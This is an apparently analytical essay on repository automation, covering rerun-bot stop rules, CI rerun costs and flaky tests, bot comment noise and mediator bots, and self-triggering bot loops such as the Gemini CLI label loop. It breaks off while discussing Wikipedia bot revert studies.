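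OpenShift's stop rule sets two limits. The first caps reruns of one version of a pull request against one version of the base branch, the branch it will merge into. When the bot reaches this limit, it pauses. If another pull request then merges, the base branch changes and the first count restarts at zero. The second caps all reruns of that version of the pull request, whatever the version of the base branch. When the bot reaches this limit, it comments `/hold`, which blocks the merge and leaves the matter to a person.

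The pause makes sense when the fault is in the base branch, because reruns are useless until somebody merges a fix, and that merge restarts the testing. But if the pull request itself is broken, each merge to the base branch sets off another round of failing reruns. Without the hold, a bot that pauses after three reruns could order sixty a day in a repository with twenty merges a day, for as long as the pull request stayed open.

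OpenShift lets each organisation or repository choose its own limits, which should probably be low in most cases. Suppose one approved change in ten is broken and always fails, while the rest are sound and face the ten jobs above. After one failure, the chance that the change is broken is only 22%, so a rerun is reasonable. If the failed jobs fail again, the chance rises to 82%. After a second failed rerun it is 99%, so a third would be almost pointless.

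A low limit on reruns works badly in projects with very unreliable tests, which may be the ones whose maintainers most want a rerun bot. If a job passed correct changes only 30% of the time, 24% of those changes would still fail after three reruns, and a limit of three would hold back all of that 24%.

Other projects have adopted simpler stop rules. *New spurious failure bot is running on GitLab* (Bryan, 2023) told Haskell developers that a new version of their retry bot would stop retrying a job that kept failing. The bot would also resend its retry commands if GitLab, another code hosting platform, did not accept them. Mergify's *Automatic CI retries in merge queue* (2026) announced retries for a commercial merge queue, with a maximum that the customer sets. The queue shows the current attempt as, for example, "attempt 2/3". Coding agents that revise their work after a review need similar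 limits on the number of rounds.

### What reruns cost

The best figures on how much extra testing reruns add come from OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing platform where developers order reruns themselves by commenting "recheck". *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 66,932 proposed changes in four OpenStack projects from August 2012 to June 2022. Developers ordered a rerun in 55% of the changes that had a failed build. When they reran a version of a change, the median number of reruns was one, but one version had 226. Cases like that were often changes submitted only to test the CI system.

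The last rerun passed for 42% of these versions. Developers had been selective, rerunning only about a quarter of the versions that failed, so a bot that reruns every failure might get a lower pass rate. But Prow's rerun bots work on pull requests that reviewers have already approved, which are probably sound more often than a typical first draft.

The reruns used 187.4 years of computing time, equivalent to about nineteen jobs running continuously for the whole period. More than half of that time, 108 years, went to versions that never passed. Maipradit and colleagues left out versions that passed on the first rerun and priced the remaining time, which was most of the total, at $1.08 million using a commercial CI service's rates. That is about $110,000 a year, a modest amount for four busy projects backed by large companies.

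Delay may matter more to developers. The median version with no rerun finished review in under 3 hours, while the median version that passed after one rerun took almost 41 hours. Rerunning the tests can't explain most of the gap, because the median rerun took 1 hour 34 minutes. Some of the remaining time probably passed before anybody noticed the failure, and a bot would shorten that wait. Versions that fail may also be harder to review.

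A later study shows why rerunning a test in one project does little to solve the underlying problem. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of results from 649 OpenStack projects and found 29,911 flaky builds. Of the OpenStack projects that use the same CI system, 55% had failures from jobs that were also flaky in other projects. One test failed 201 times across 16 projects, and developers suspected a change in an outside package that all the projects relied on. Each project could rerun the test and carry on without anyone fixing it. The paper also cites a Google figure that rerunning flaky tests used between 2% and 16% of the company's computing resources.

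### Faults that pass on another try

Reruns also let real faults through. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the chance that the test passes at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The rerun bot cannot distinguish such a fault from bad luck, and Tide merges the change.

This makes the second rerun hard to justify. With ten jobs as above, and only failed jobs running again, it lets through about another 2% of sound changes, but also another 12.5% of changes with a fault that appears half the time. Once such a fault is in the main branch, it can make other people's tests fail too. If it affects one of the ten jobs, a sound change's chance of passing them all on the first attempt falls from 60% to 30%, and the project needs more reruns.

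OpenShift also retries tests inside the job. If an end-to-end test (one that exercises the whole system) fails, the job can rerun it and pass if the second try succeeds. With one such retry, a fault that makes a test fail half the time gets past a single job run 75% of the time, and past at least one of three job runs 98.4% of the time.

In *Eliminate E2E Retry Loophole*, Goodwin, an OpenShift engineer, called the inner layer of retries "dangerous" because a test can start failing much more often than in earlier releases without anyone being able to see it. Goodwin wanted to keep retries but stop a successful one from erasing the failure before it. That seems right, since the repeated results are useful evidence about the test and the project has already spent the computing time to produce them.

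Removing retries can cause false alarms in the short term. When some Kubernetes tests in OpenShift lost their retries, the monitoring reported a wave of regressions, according to Red Hat's *Mass regressions caused by loss of flake retries on k8s OTE tests*. The tests were behaving roughly as before, but the monitoring was comparing the new failure rate with an old rate that counted many of the same failures as flakes.

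Kubernetes made a similar change deliberately. In *No more ginkgo.flakeAttempts=2 for e2e tests as of 2019-12-13*, Crickenberger (2019) announced that jobs would no longer retry failed end-to-end tests, because retries had let flaky tests go unnoticed. Three days after the switch, developer Wojciech Tyczynski reported needing 17 retests to merge one pull request and doubted that the project was ready. Others were already moving the worst tests out of the required set. By early January 2020, Crickenberger reported that the effort had uncovered some real bugs and that developers had fixed a number of flaky tests. In *Zero flake policy*, Ojea (2023) credited years of work across the project with keeping the tests reliable, and proposed making zero tolerance of flaky tests a written rule.

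Reruns can also change how people treat failures. In *Risk Analysis of CI Job Run Failures to Help Engineers Spot Signal*, Goodwin described OpenShift developers missing or ignoring failed jobs because they did not trust them. Some jobs passed less than 30% of the time. That rate includes runs on broken changes, so it overstates the flakiness, but a developer who sees a job fail most days will learn little from one more failure. Goodwin thought fixing all the tests was infeasible and instead proposed an automated comment that compares each failure with the test's usual record. A failure in a test that normally passes 40% of the time would count as low risk, while two failures in a test that normally passes 99% would count as high risk.

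OpenShift built this tool partly to catch regressions that "happened a few times and then passed", according to its *Pull Request Testing* page. The tool adds another bot comment to the pull request. In an earlier version of the page, the comment is limited to tests that failed in consecutive jobs, to avoid flagging flaky ones. That filter also removes many intermittent faults. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test passes on the first or second attempt 75% of the time, and in those cases it never fails twice in a row.

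### The case for keeping reruns

Retries can be stricter than this. In *Aggressive intra-job test retries on presubmits*, Benjamin proposed retrying tests more within a job to reduce reruns of whole jobs. If a test fails within two minutes, the job repeats it up to ten times. Four or more failures count as a real failure, and fewer count as a flake. Benjamin expected "only a marginal chance" of introducing a regression.

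The arithmetic mostly supports this. If a fault makes a test fail half the time and the test has just failed once, a single retry misses the fault half the time. Under Benjamin's rule, the fault is missed only about 9% of the time if the first failure counts as one of the ten results. A test that fails 5% of the time by chance would still almost never reach four failures. More retries can therefore be safer than one if the rule counts failures instead of accepting the first pass. The rule can't help when the test passes the first time despite the fault, because nothing is rerun.

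KubeVirt uses the number of reruns as a sign of trouble. It tracks the share of pull requests that merge with no retest. In *Details Summary of merged-prs-with-no-retest in ci-health*, ycui asked for the details behind that figure so that developers could see why the other pull requests needed retests. Some OpenStack reviewers may also see reruns as a sign of trouble. One told Maipradit and colleagues that a change with many rechecks was less likely to get a prompt review.

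The argument for Tide's own retests is that they catch conflicts between pull requests, a separate problem from flaky tests. Suppose one pull request renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name. Each passes alone, but the main branch breaks when both merge. Once one has merged, testing the other against the latest main branch catches the conflict. However, a pull request whose jobs have all passed may have to wait several more hours, as a Prow maintainer at Red Hat noted in the abstract for a June 2026 talk, DevConf.CZ's *OpenShift CI* (2026). The maintainer asked what OpenShift would save and risk by stopping these retests, and pointed out that some of the passing results could be a month old.

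A project could compromise by accepting test results from the past few hours and rerunning tests with older results. This would save many runs, but occasionally two incompatible changes would merge. Every approved pull request that ran the affected tests would then fail, and the rerun bot would order reruns for each one until it reached its limits or somebody fixed the main branch.

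## Many bots commenting on one pull request

Unlike rerun bots, which post comments for other programs to read, most bots post comments for people. These comments rarely set off further automation, so their loop gain is close to zero, but they cause trouble by piling up. A project might install one bot to report test results, another to report coverage (the share of the code that its tests run) and a third to check formatting. Each posts its report whether or not another bot has just done so. A new push usually starts all of them again, so the number of comments can reach the number of bots multiplied by the number of pushes, or forty comments for five bots and eight pushes.

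### Complaints from projects

Even a single bot can flood a pull request with comments. Eclipse Che, an open-source platform for writing software in a browser, ran three CI jobs after each commit, and its bot posted a comment for each job. In *che-bot PR comments*, a message to the project's mailing list, a developer complained that important remarks were easy to miss and that pull requests with over 100 comments were not uncommon.

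WildFly, a Java application server, had a bot that commented when each test job started and finished. As the project added jobs, the comments became "almost like spam", according to the developer tomaz. The project moved the results to status checks, the pass or fail marks that GitHub shows outside the conversation, and kept comments only for failed builds. Developers could then no longer follow the results by email and had to open the pull request to see whether everything had passed.

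Kubernetes already used status checks, but its bot, Prow, also posted comments. Each time the results changed, Prow deleted its old comment and, if any test had failed, posted a new one. In the issue *reconsider posting CI comments on every test failure*, BenTheElder objected that this drowned out people's comments and sent reviewers too many notifications, and proposed using status checks alone. The bot's comments could also be out of date. The issue is still open, with a label that stops another bot from closing it for inactivity. Prow's developers did remove some of the bot's automatic replies in January 2023, according to Prow's *Documentation*.

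For *Don't Disturb Me*, Mairieli Wessel and three colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners about bots on pull requests. Twelve named noise, the problem mentioned most often. They meant long comments, comments that came too often or at a bad time, and actions nobody had asked for. Some said the noise made them overlook comments from people.

The timing of a bot's comment could matter as much as its length. One maintainer said that a welcome message does no harm if it appears within a second or two, while the contributor still has the page open. If it appears three minutes later, the contributor gets a notification and comes back expecting a question from a person.

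Eight interviewees said that having several bots in one repository made these problems worse. One blamed "30 different bots", each posting on its own schedule, though the number may not be literal, since no interviewee reported experience with more than six. The researchers recruited partly from repositories with three or more bots, so twelve out of 21 is not an estimate of how many GitHub developers have this problem. People disagreed about what counts as noise. A detailed report that annoys an experienced maintainer may help a newcomer, although one interviewee worried that even one or two large comments would be too much for newcomers.

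In *The Secret Life of Bots in Pull Requests*, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 16,989 pull requests in 128 Apache Software Foundation projects. They identified 29 bot accounts, which had performed 22,208 of 436,057 recorded actions, or about 5%. Comments made up 77.1% of the bots' actions, so they left roughly 17,000 comments, an average of one per pull request. This average makes the problem look smaller than it is where bots are used, because only 30% of the projects had adopted them. If those projects received 30% of the pull requests, they averaged more than three bot comments on each, and some pull requests must have had many more.

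Bots also tend to comment early. *Understanding the Time to First Response In GitHub Pull Requests* (2023) examined 111,094 pull requests in ten popular projects and found that the first response often came from a bot. A project's response times can therefore look short while contributors are still waiting for a person to reply.

### What changed when projects added review bots

Complaints don't show whether a bot is worth its noise. *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021) compares 1,194 projects before and after each adopted a review bot. All but four used Codecov or Coveralls, which comment on coverage by fixed rules. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after, then looks for a break between them. In simplified form, the model is

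log(outcome) = a + b × month + c × adopted + d × months since adoption + controls.

The term "adopted" is 0 before the bot arrives and 1 afterward, so c measures the jump at adoption and d measures the change in the monthly trend. The model covers a year on each side and leaves out the 30 days around adoption. Converted to approximate percentages, the results were:

| Outcome | Monthly trend before | Jump at adoption | Monthly trend after |
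|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +0.4% | +10% | +0.8% |
| Unmerged pull requests | −0.4% | −15% | −0.8% |
| People's comments on merged pull requests | None detected | +2% | −0.3% |
| Time to merge | +2.7% | +29% | No detectable change in trend |
| Time to close unmerged pull requests | +1.2% | None detected | −1.6% |

Projects merged more pull requests, rejected fewer, and rejected them faster, but they took longer to merge. Time to merge jumped by about as much as it had previously grown in nine months.

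*Quality Gatekeepers* also concludes that people commented less on merged pull requests after adoption. The coefficients only weakly support this. Comments rose by about 2.3% at adoption and then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend, so they stayed above that trend for most of the first year. In a data set this large, even a very small change can be statistically significant.

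Twelve developers offered explanations in interviews, for example that reviewers no longer had to ask for missing tests themselves. That explanation is plausible, but the interviewer had first told the developers the results and asked them to guess the reasons, so their answers are not independent evidence that the bots caused the changes.

The main weakness of this design is that the estimated effect of the bot includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If a project installs a coverage bot in the same month that it writes clearer rules for contributors and recruits two maintainers, all three changes could increase the number of merges, and the model cannot separate their effects. Some of the controls can also hide part of a bot's effect. The model for time to merge holds the number of comments constant, so if a bot leads people to comment more, the estimate leaves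 out any delay that the extra discussion causes.

Projects may also adopt bots because things are going badly. *When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) followed 2,991 projects for two years before and after their first bot. One of its measures of conflict was how often contributors overwrote one another's recent lines of code in a chain. These chains had been getting more frequent before adoption, then fell by 18% in the adoption month. If projects adopt bots when conflict is at its worst, conflict would ease somewhat even if the bots did nothing. Shi and Gong point out that conflict fell below its earlier range, which counts against that explanation. But they had no comparison group, and they describe their results as associations rather than effects. Comparing adopters with similar projects that adopted later would be a better test.

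They also wrongly cite the earlier review-bot research as showing that such bots shorten merge times. In that research, merges took longer when projects adopted a bot, and only rejections became faster.

Neither study can measure the harm from noise well, because both left out projects that soon gave up on their bot, probably including those where it annoyed people most. Shi and Gong counted a bot as adopted only if it was active in at least two of the next six months. *Quality Gatekeepers* excluded 272 projects where the bot had not commented in the last four months of the period.

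*Quality Gatekeepers* also excluded 274 projects that used more than one of the studied bots or other kinds of bot, to isolate the effect of each, so its results describe one bot working alone. Shi and Gong measured how often bots acted in threads that other bots had started, and detected no link with conflict among the human contributors. However, they measured conflict by overwritten code, so they could have missed cases where a maintainer overlooked an important comment.

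### A bot that summarises the others

The simplest remedy is for bots to post fewer comments. *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* recommends a status check when a bot has only a pass or fail to report, and a short comment when a developer needs details to act on. *TagDebt* (2026) follows these guidelines in designing a bot to manage technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later work harder).

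But a project often can't redesign the bots it installs, so Wessel, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *Bots for Pull Requests*, explored a mediator bot that presents the other bots' output in one place. They showed 32 practitioners a short film about an overwhelmed maintainer, set about ten years in the future, and asked them to design the mediator. The sessions produced 22 ideas. Eleven participants wanted summaries, eleven wanted a separate space for bots, and seven wanted the mediator to keep only the latest information, for example by updating a single comment.

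The researchers then built a mock-up with a separate tab for bots and showed it to 15 of the participants. Fourteen said they would use it and 13 preferred it to GitHub's existing page. The participants may have been inclined to favor it, because they had helped produce the ideas behind it and 20 of the original 32 had come through the researchers' contacts. Ten of the 15 asked for markers in the main conversation showing where a bot had commented, because moving the comments to another tab had removed context. For example, a person's reply of "I'll fix that" makes little sense when the bot warning it answers is in another tab.

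### Testing FunnelBot

In *Together or Apart?*, Ribeiro, Nascimento and colleagues (2022) built FunnelBot, a working mediator. A project chooses which bots may report on its pull requests. FunnelBot stops them from commenting directly, sorts their reports into categories and posts a single comment, with each category collapsed until a reader opens it.

The researchers tested FunnelBot on a copy of Ariakit, an open-source project that used four bots. They could not run one of them because it was private, so they replaced it with two common bots. They recruited 25 student volunteers, 19 of whom had never dealt with a bot on GitHub. Each student played a new contributor and had to work out the state of a pull request and what it still needed before merging. Thirteen saw separate bot comments first and twelve saw FunnelBot first. After a survey, the students switched to the other format with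 a different pull request, then compared the two formats.

The first survey gave FunnelBot little support. Of those who had seen separate comments, 92% thought the information was appropriate for deciding what to do next, compared with 75% of those who had seen FunnelBot. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. The only statistically significant difference also went against FunnelBot. A quarter of the FunnelBot group called the information unnecessary, while nobody in the other group did (p = 0.037). Even this is weak evidence, because the survey had eight questions. If the formats were equally good and the answers independent, there would be about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one p-value below 0.05.

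FunnelBot did better once students had seen both formats. Eighteen of the 25 found it the faster way to locate information, and 17 said that separate bots made searching difficult. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that FunnelBot organises the information better. The students' preferences support this conclusion, but the study does not report whether they found the right answer more often or sooner. It also could not show how FunnelBot would affect experienced maintainers who receive notifications from dozens of pull requests a week, the group with the strongest complaints about noise.

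### What a mediator can lose

A mediator also creates a single point of failure. Suppose each of five bots independently fails to post 1% of the time. All five reports would then be lost on one pull request in ten billion (0.01⁵). If the reports all pass through a mediator that also fails 1% of the time, all five are lost on about one pull request in a hundred. A reader may also assume from a missing summary that the bots had nothing to report.

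A summary can be wrong even when the mediator is running. In *Github PR comment often not up to date*, a Codecov user reported that the bot updated its comment as each test job finished, but sometimes failed to update it after the last one. The comment then showed a drop in coverage that had not happened. Waiting for every job would avoid this, but one slow job would then delay the whole report. Similarly, if a mediator waited for every bot, one slow bot could delay the comments from all the others.

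A mediator that filters out more comments risks losing more useful ones. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a system that combines comments from several language-model reviewers. The system merges comments about the same line and discards any that the model itself scored below a set confidence threshold. This should remove many poor comments, but a reviewer may report an unusual security flaw with low confidence. If the filter discards that comment, the maintainer will not know there was anything to check.

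Mediators can also interfere with other automation. A mediator that withheld a rerun bot's `/retest` comment would prevent the rerun, and one that copied the command into its summary might trigger a rerun by accident.

Most projects should probably try status checks first. These would have dealt with most of the comments at Eclipse Che, WildFly and Kubernetes without adding another bot. A mediator bot makes more sense when several bots have details to report, as long as it collapses or links to the original reports instead of deleting them. Each bot should also keep its own required status check, so a serious failure still blocks the merge even if the mediator's summary leaves it out.

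## Bots that answer themselves or undo each other

A bot that reacts to comments, pushes or labels may also react to its own. If each reaction produces one more event of the kind that triggered it, the loop gain is 1.

### A notice that triggered itself

In October 2020 Lin Zang, a contributor to OpenJDK (the open-source version of the Java platform), asked on a project mailing list how to stop the "openjdk bot" from repeatedly adding the same comment to a pull request. The comment thanked `@openjdk[bot]` for commenting and asked it to tick a box accepting the project's terms of use. Holmes (2020), in *[openjdk bot] keep adding duplicated message in PR*, replied that others had noticed "the bots talking to themselves" and reported it internally.

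Holmes did not explain the cause, but the wording of the notice suggests this chain:

1. An account posts a comment.
2. A program checks whether the account belongs to a registered contributor or has accepted the terms.
3. If not, the program withholds the comment and posts a notice addressed to that account.
4. The notice is also a comment, and the bot's account has not accepted the terms either, so the program returns to step 2.

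A person can end this by ticking the box, but the bot could not, and apparently nobody had added its account to the exemption list. Holmes wrote "bots", in the plural, so it is unclear whether one account was answering itself or one bot kept addressing another. If two bots were involved, a check that ignored only the program's own name would not have been enough.

A bot can also repeat itself without reacting to any event. *Community garden robot run amok*, a thread on the forum of the Maslow cutting machine project, describes a merge bot that posted the same comment every couple of minutes. The developer who reported it guessed that the bot ran on a timer, tried to merge a pull request that was due, failed, and found it still due at the next run. The bot's owner confirmed that it lacked permission to merge, and promised to fix that and make the bot comment only once. Limiting the comments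 was probably the more useful change, because a merge can fail for many other reasons.

### A version number that kept rising

In May 2026 a release workflow looped for three weeks. A developer opened the release pull request and found 119 commits, each raising the version number by one, with no other changes between them.

The workflow ran on every push to a branch called `staging`. Once the build and tests passed, it made a commit with a higher version number, then opened a pull request to merge `staging` into the main branch or edited the existing one. The original version pushed the new commit only when it opened a new pull request. That push started the workflow again, but a pull request was now open, so the second run did not push its commit. The chain ended there, and the commit was lost when the temporary machine running the job shut down.

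Losing the commit was a bug because the open pull request showed an old version number. Somebody fixed it by making the workflow push in both cases, and a later cleanup combined the two copies of the push command. But the missing push had, by accident, been the only thing preventing a loop. Now every push to `staging` produced a version commit, and pushing that commit started the workflow again.

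The tests had to pass before each new commit, which slowed the loop to about one commit every four hours. This limited the damage but probably also helped the loop go unnoticed. A loop committing every few seconds would have created thousands of commits, and someone would have noticed on the first day.

To end the loop, the developer added a condition that skips the release job when the bot's account started the run. The bot's push still starts the workflow, so the build and tests run once more, but no new commit follows.

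Many workflows that edit their own repository need no such condition because they write only when something has changed. A workflow that formats code stops after one extra run, since the code is already formatted. A workflow that bumps the version number keeps triggering itself, because each run produces a new number. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, a commenter described the same fault in a workflow that regenerated a file after every commit and pushed it if it had changed. The file included the time it was created, so it changed on every run.

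### GitHub's guard and why teams bypass it

To prevent these loops, GitHub does not normally start new workflow runs in response to events created with a workflow's default token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The exceptions listed in its documentation are `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events, which explicitly request a workflow run, and CI runs that a person approves.

The guard did not stop the version loop because the release workflow used a GitHub App token, which the guard does not cover. Teams use such tokens for two main reasons.

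One is that they want one workflow to start another. GitHub has tutorials for a workflow that adds a triage label to each new issue and for one that posts a comment when an issue is labeled `help wanted`. Suppose a project adapts the first workflow to add `help wanted` to some issues and expects the second to comment on them. With the default token, the label appears but the comment does not. With an app's token or a personal access token, the label starts the second workflow.

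The other reason is that the default token covers only the workflow's own repository, but a workflow may need to check who belongs to the organisation that owns that repository. *Label gate* describes automation in OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, that uses an app's token both to edit labels and to look up team members.

LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had a workflow that required pull requests to have a linked issue. Maintainers were supposed to be able to override this requirement, but according to Mason Daugherty, who fixed the workflow, the override had never worked. The workflow tried to look up organisation members with the default token, which did not belong to a member, so GitHub always refused the lookup. The code did not handle the refusal and crashed, which also stopped the ordinary check for a linked issue.

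A team that changes tokens only to look up members can therefore accidentally lose the loop guard. It could avoid this by using the app's token for the lookup and the default token for the edit.

Even with the default token, the guard covers only workflows. GitHub still sends webhooks to bots on outside servers, and if one of those bots replies using its own token, the reply can start the original workflow again. The guard also doesn't stop a bot that runs on a timer, like the one at Maslow.

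Teams that the guard doesn't protect have to write their own checks, usually based on account names, and these can fail. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had built a bot that checked for its own name, but the name sometimes appeared as a user ID in another form, and the bot then answered itself. Another described a bot with several separate behaviours, each of which had to check for the bot's own messages. The developer of a new behaviour might leave out the check, wrongly assuming that the main program does it.

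A broader check ignores all bots. The discussion of *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode*, a change to a tool that runs Anthropic's Claude in GitHub workflows, describes this as the default in one mode. Without it, Claude could push code and the push could start Claude again. Users can allow specific bots or all of them. A project that wants Claude to work on Dependabot's pull requests has to allow Dependabot, and each exception like this brings back a way that a loop could form.

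### The Gemini CLI label loop

On January 15, 2026, a much faster loop appeared in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line. Automation there repeatedly added and removed the label `status/need-triage` on issue 16728. GitHub hides part of long threads, and this one had "4609 remaining items" hidden. Commenters on Hacker News found four more affected issues, all opened the same day.

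Gemini CLI's release notes list the changes that probably caused and ended the loop. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, in the order they were opened.

| Number | Type | What the title or record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 16657 | Pull request | Always apply `status/need-triage` and never clear it automatically |
| 16707 | Pull request | Enforce permissions for the label `help wanted` |
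| 16723, 16725, 16728, 16732, 16734 | Issues | The label loop |
| 16746 | Pull request | Prevent a "label-enforcer loop" by ignoring all bots |
| 16751 | Pull request | Enforce a "maintainer only" label and fix the bot loop |
| 16762 | Pull request | Enforce labels with permission checks |

According to Gemini CLI's build notes, that day's test version already included the first change. The maintainers merged the second soon afterward. The timing suggests that the loop began once both rules were in place.

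A commenter who looked into the fix gave the same explanation. One automation added the label, and another removed it because the bot that had added it failed a check of organisation membership. The most likely sequence is:

1. Somebody opens an issue, and the automation adds `status/need-triage` under the name `gemini-cli[bot]`.
2. The new label triggers the permission rule. The bot is not a member of the organisation, so the rule removes the label and posts an explanation.
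3. The removal triggers the triage rule, which restores the label and posts an explanation of its own.
4. The restored label triggers the permission rule again, as in step 2.

The two rules may have been in separate workflows or in one. A single workflow that reversed every label change by an unauthorised account would have produced much the same record, with the bot undoing its own last action each time.

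GitHub's guard did not stop the loop, apparently because the workflow used an app token instead of the default token. Actions taken with the default token appear under `github-actions[bot]`, but the ones in the loop appeared under an app's name. Another workflow in the Gemini CLI repository, *Assign Issue on Comment*, also generates an app token before it acts.

The first label on some issues may have come from the project's bug report form rather than the bot. The maintainers removed `status/need-triage` from that form a few days later. GitHub attributes a label added by a form to the person who submits the report, so an outsider's report could have arrived with a label that the outsider had no permission to add. The permission rule would then have removed it.

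The loop's exact duration is unclear. According to Gemini CLI's record, a version change numbered 16738 had merged by 08:35 that day, so people must have opened all five affected issues before then. The first fix came later. A Hacker News commenter said the loop lasted under 24 hours, which would mean an average of at least one entry every 19 seconds.

### Two reasonable rules

Both rules had a good purpose. The triage label marks issues that still need sorting. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* describes a later version of the project's automation, in which an hourly job looks for issues that have this label or no labels at all. Restoring the label prevents the job from skipping an issue that has other labels but has lost this one.

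The permission rule protected decisions that belonged to maintainers. In *Assign Issue on Comment*, contributors can claim up to three issues at a time by posting `/assign`, but only issues with the label `help wanted`. Anyone who could add that label could open up work that the maintainers had reserved.

Either rule alone would have settled after one action. The triage rule would have added the label and left it, and the permission rule would have removed the label and left it off. Together they had nowhere to settle:

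| State of the issue | Triage rule | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label present, added by the bot | No action | Removes the label |
| Label absent | Restores the label | No action |

The conflict depended on the permission check wrongly failing the bot's account. If the bot had passed, neither rule would have acted in the first row.

In the sequence above, each label change triggered a comment and the opposite label change, and the comment triggered nothing. The loop gain, or the average number of events triggered per event, was therefore (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The thread grew at a steady rate rather than exponentially, but nothing in the rules would have ended it.

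If half of the 4,609 hidden entries were comments, the rest were about 2,300 label changes, or 1,150 full rounds of adding and removing a label. One commenter's figure of 4,600 rounds was probably about four times too high.

A loop this long requires very reliable automation. If each label change had a 1% chance of failing to trigger the next, the chain would have ended after about 100 changes on average. For an even chance of reaching 2,300 changes, the failure rate would have to be about one in 3,300, unless something else restarted the loop. GitHub evidently started these small jobs almost every time, and projects normally want that reliability.

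The main nuisance for people was probably email. A commenter estimated that this one issue generated 46,000 messages, assuming ten people were following it. About half that number is more likely, since label changes don't normally send email. Another commenter thought GitHub would combine some of the messages, which would reduce the number further.

### Three fixes in a row

The commenter who explained the loop credited pull request 16762 with fixing it, but the release notes list two earlier attempts. The first made the label rule ignore all bots, which should have broken the loop. It was probably incomplete, because the title of the second also mentions fixing a bot loop. Pull request 16762, the third attempt, replaced the original check with a more careful test of permissions.

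Ignoring all bots does not depend on identifying a particular account correctly, but it lets a faulty or badly configured bot change any label it has access to. Checking permissions is more precise, though the loop can return if the check is wrong about a bot. The Gemini CLI team changed its test for maintainers again in pull request 17060, this time using `author_association`, GitHub's record of how an account is connected to a repository.

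LangChain also replaced its organisation check with a check of repository permissions, though its original check had failed for a different reason. LangChain's program could not look up whether a person was a member, while Gemini CLI's program looked up an app, which could not be a member. When the check failed, LangChain's workflow crashed, which blocked useful work but could not keep a loop going. Gemini CLI's workflow treated the failure as a reason to act.

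A rule that reverses other accounts' actions is safer if it leaves the label alone when the membership check fails or returns an unclear result. That would not have helped if the check had correctly reported that the bot was not a member. A stop rule would have worked in either case. If the automation had to ask a maintainer after reversing the same label on the same issue twice in an hour, the bot would have added fewer than ten entries to the thread.

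### The part played by the language model

The bot had the name of Google's AI system, and some people on Hacker News took the incident as an AI arguing with itself. The language model probably played no part in the loop, which needed only two ordinary rules and a failed permission check. Commenters noted that the bot alternated between two messages with the same wording each time. *Assign Issue on Comment* works in a similar way, with replies written into the workflow file and only details such as the contributor's name filled in.

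Gemini CLI does use a Gemini model to sort issues. According to *Automation and triage processes*, the model labels new and reopened issues by subject, type and priority. The hourly job can run the model again on issues that still need triage, but a label change does not trigger a run. If this setup was in place in January, the model would have run on an affected issue at most about 25 times in a day, compared with some 2,300 label changes.

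Several commenters wondered who was paying for the model. One doubted that the bot was an official Google project, because its app belonged to an individual's account. A commenter who works for GitHub replied that the owner was a Google employee and that each organisation supplies its own key for the model, so Google would have paid for any use of it. The commenter explained that ordinary members of an organisation could not create apps in its name, so apps often started on personal accounts and stayed there after a project came to depend on them. That makes it harder for an outsider to know whom to contact when a bot misbehaves.

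A similar loop could cost more if the labels started a language model. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows, a service for running AI agents on repository events, describes how to start an agent when someone adds a particular label. If both rules in the Gemini CLI loop had worked this way, the roughly 2,300 label changes would have started about as many model runs on one issue.

### Rules that can share a label

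Other projects use similar labels without this risk. GitHub's command-line tool has a workflow, preserved in Debian's *issueauto.yml*, that adds `needs-triage` to issues from people who are not public members of the organisation. It uses a separate token and a membership check, as Gemini CLI's automation did. But it runs only when somebody opens an issue, so if another bot removed the label, the workflow would not restore it, and the chain would end after two label changes. The drawback is that an issue could lose its label by mistake and drop out of view, which Gemini CLI's triage rule was meant to prevent.

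GitLab's automation adds labels that show which part of the product an issue concerns. According to GitLab's *Triage Operations*, a person who disagrees with a label can remove it and add another that turns the automation off for that issue. This works well for people who know about the second label, but a bot that only removed the first would leave the automation on.

OpenTelemetry uses one workflow to both add and remove its approval labels. The workflow normally removes the label `missing:docs-approval` once a member of the documentation team approves a pull request, but it adds the label if any reviewer has asked for changes. These rules conflict when one reviewer approves and another asks for changes. The request for changes always takes priority, so the label stays until the reviewer withdraws or resolves the request.

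## Wikipedia's bot fights and the dispute over how to count them

The best-known claim that harmless bots fight each other comes from research on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is not a code hosting platform, but bots do much of its routine work, and it publicly records every version of every page and the account that made each change. Researchers can use these records to look for every case in which one bot undid another's edit. This is much harder on GitHub, where a bot can undo a label, a comment or a commit, and each leaves a different kind of record. Two teams searched Wikipedia's records and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

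### What the first study measured

In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) compared how often bots and people undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia. Their data run from the site's launch in January 2001 to 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. Of 6,627 suspected bot accounts, they confirmed 1,549.

They measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. To find them, they computed a hash, a short code derived from the full text, for each version of each article. If two versions had the same hash, the later edit had restored the earlier text. They counted this as a revert of whoever had made the first change after the earlier version.

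Over the decade, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times. Wired's *Internet Bots Fight Each Other Because They're All Too Human* (2017) took this to mean that bots are far more likely to argue than people. But bots also make far more edits, and a table in Tsvetkova and colleagues' 2016 preprint shows how much that matters:

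| Edition | Reverts per bot | Bot-bot reverts per edit | Reverts per person | Person-person reverts per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104.6 | 0.002 | 3.1 | 0.079 |
| German | 24.1 | 0.004 | 2.2 | 0.069 |
| Portuguese | 185.0 | 0.006 | 2.3 | 0.066 |
| Arabic | 161.7 | 0.011 | 2.2 | 0.044 |

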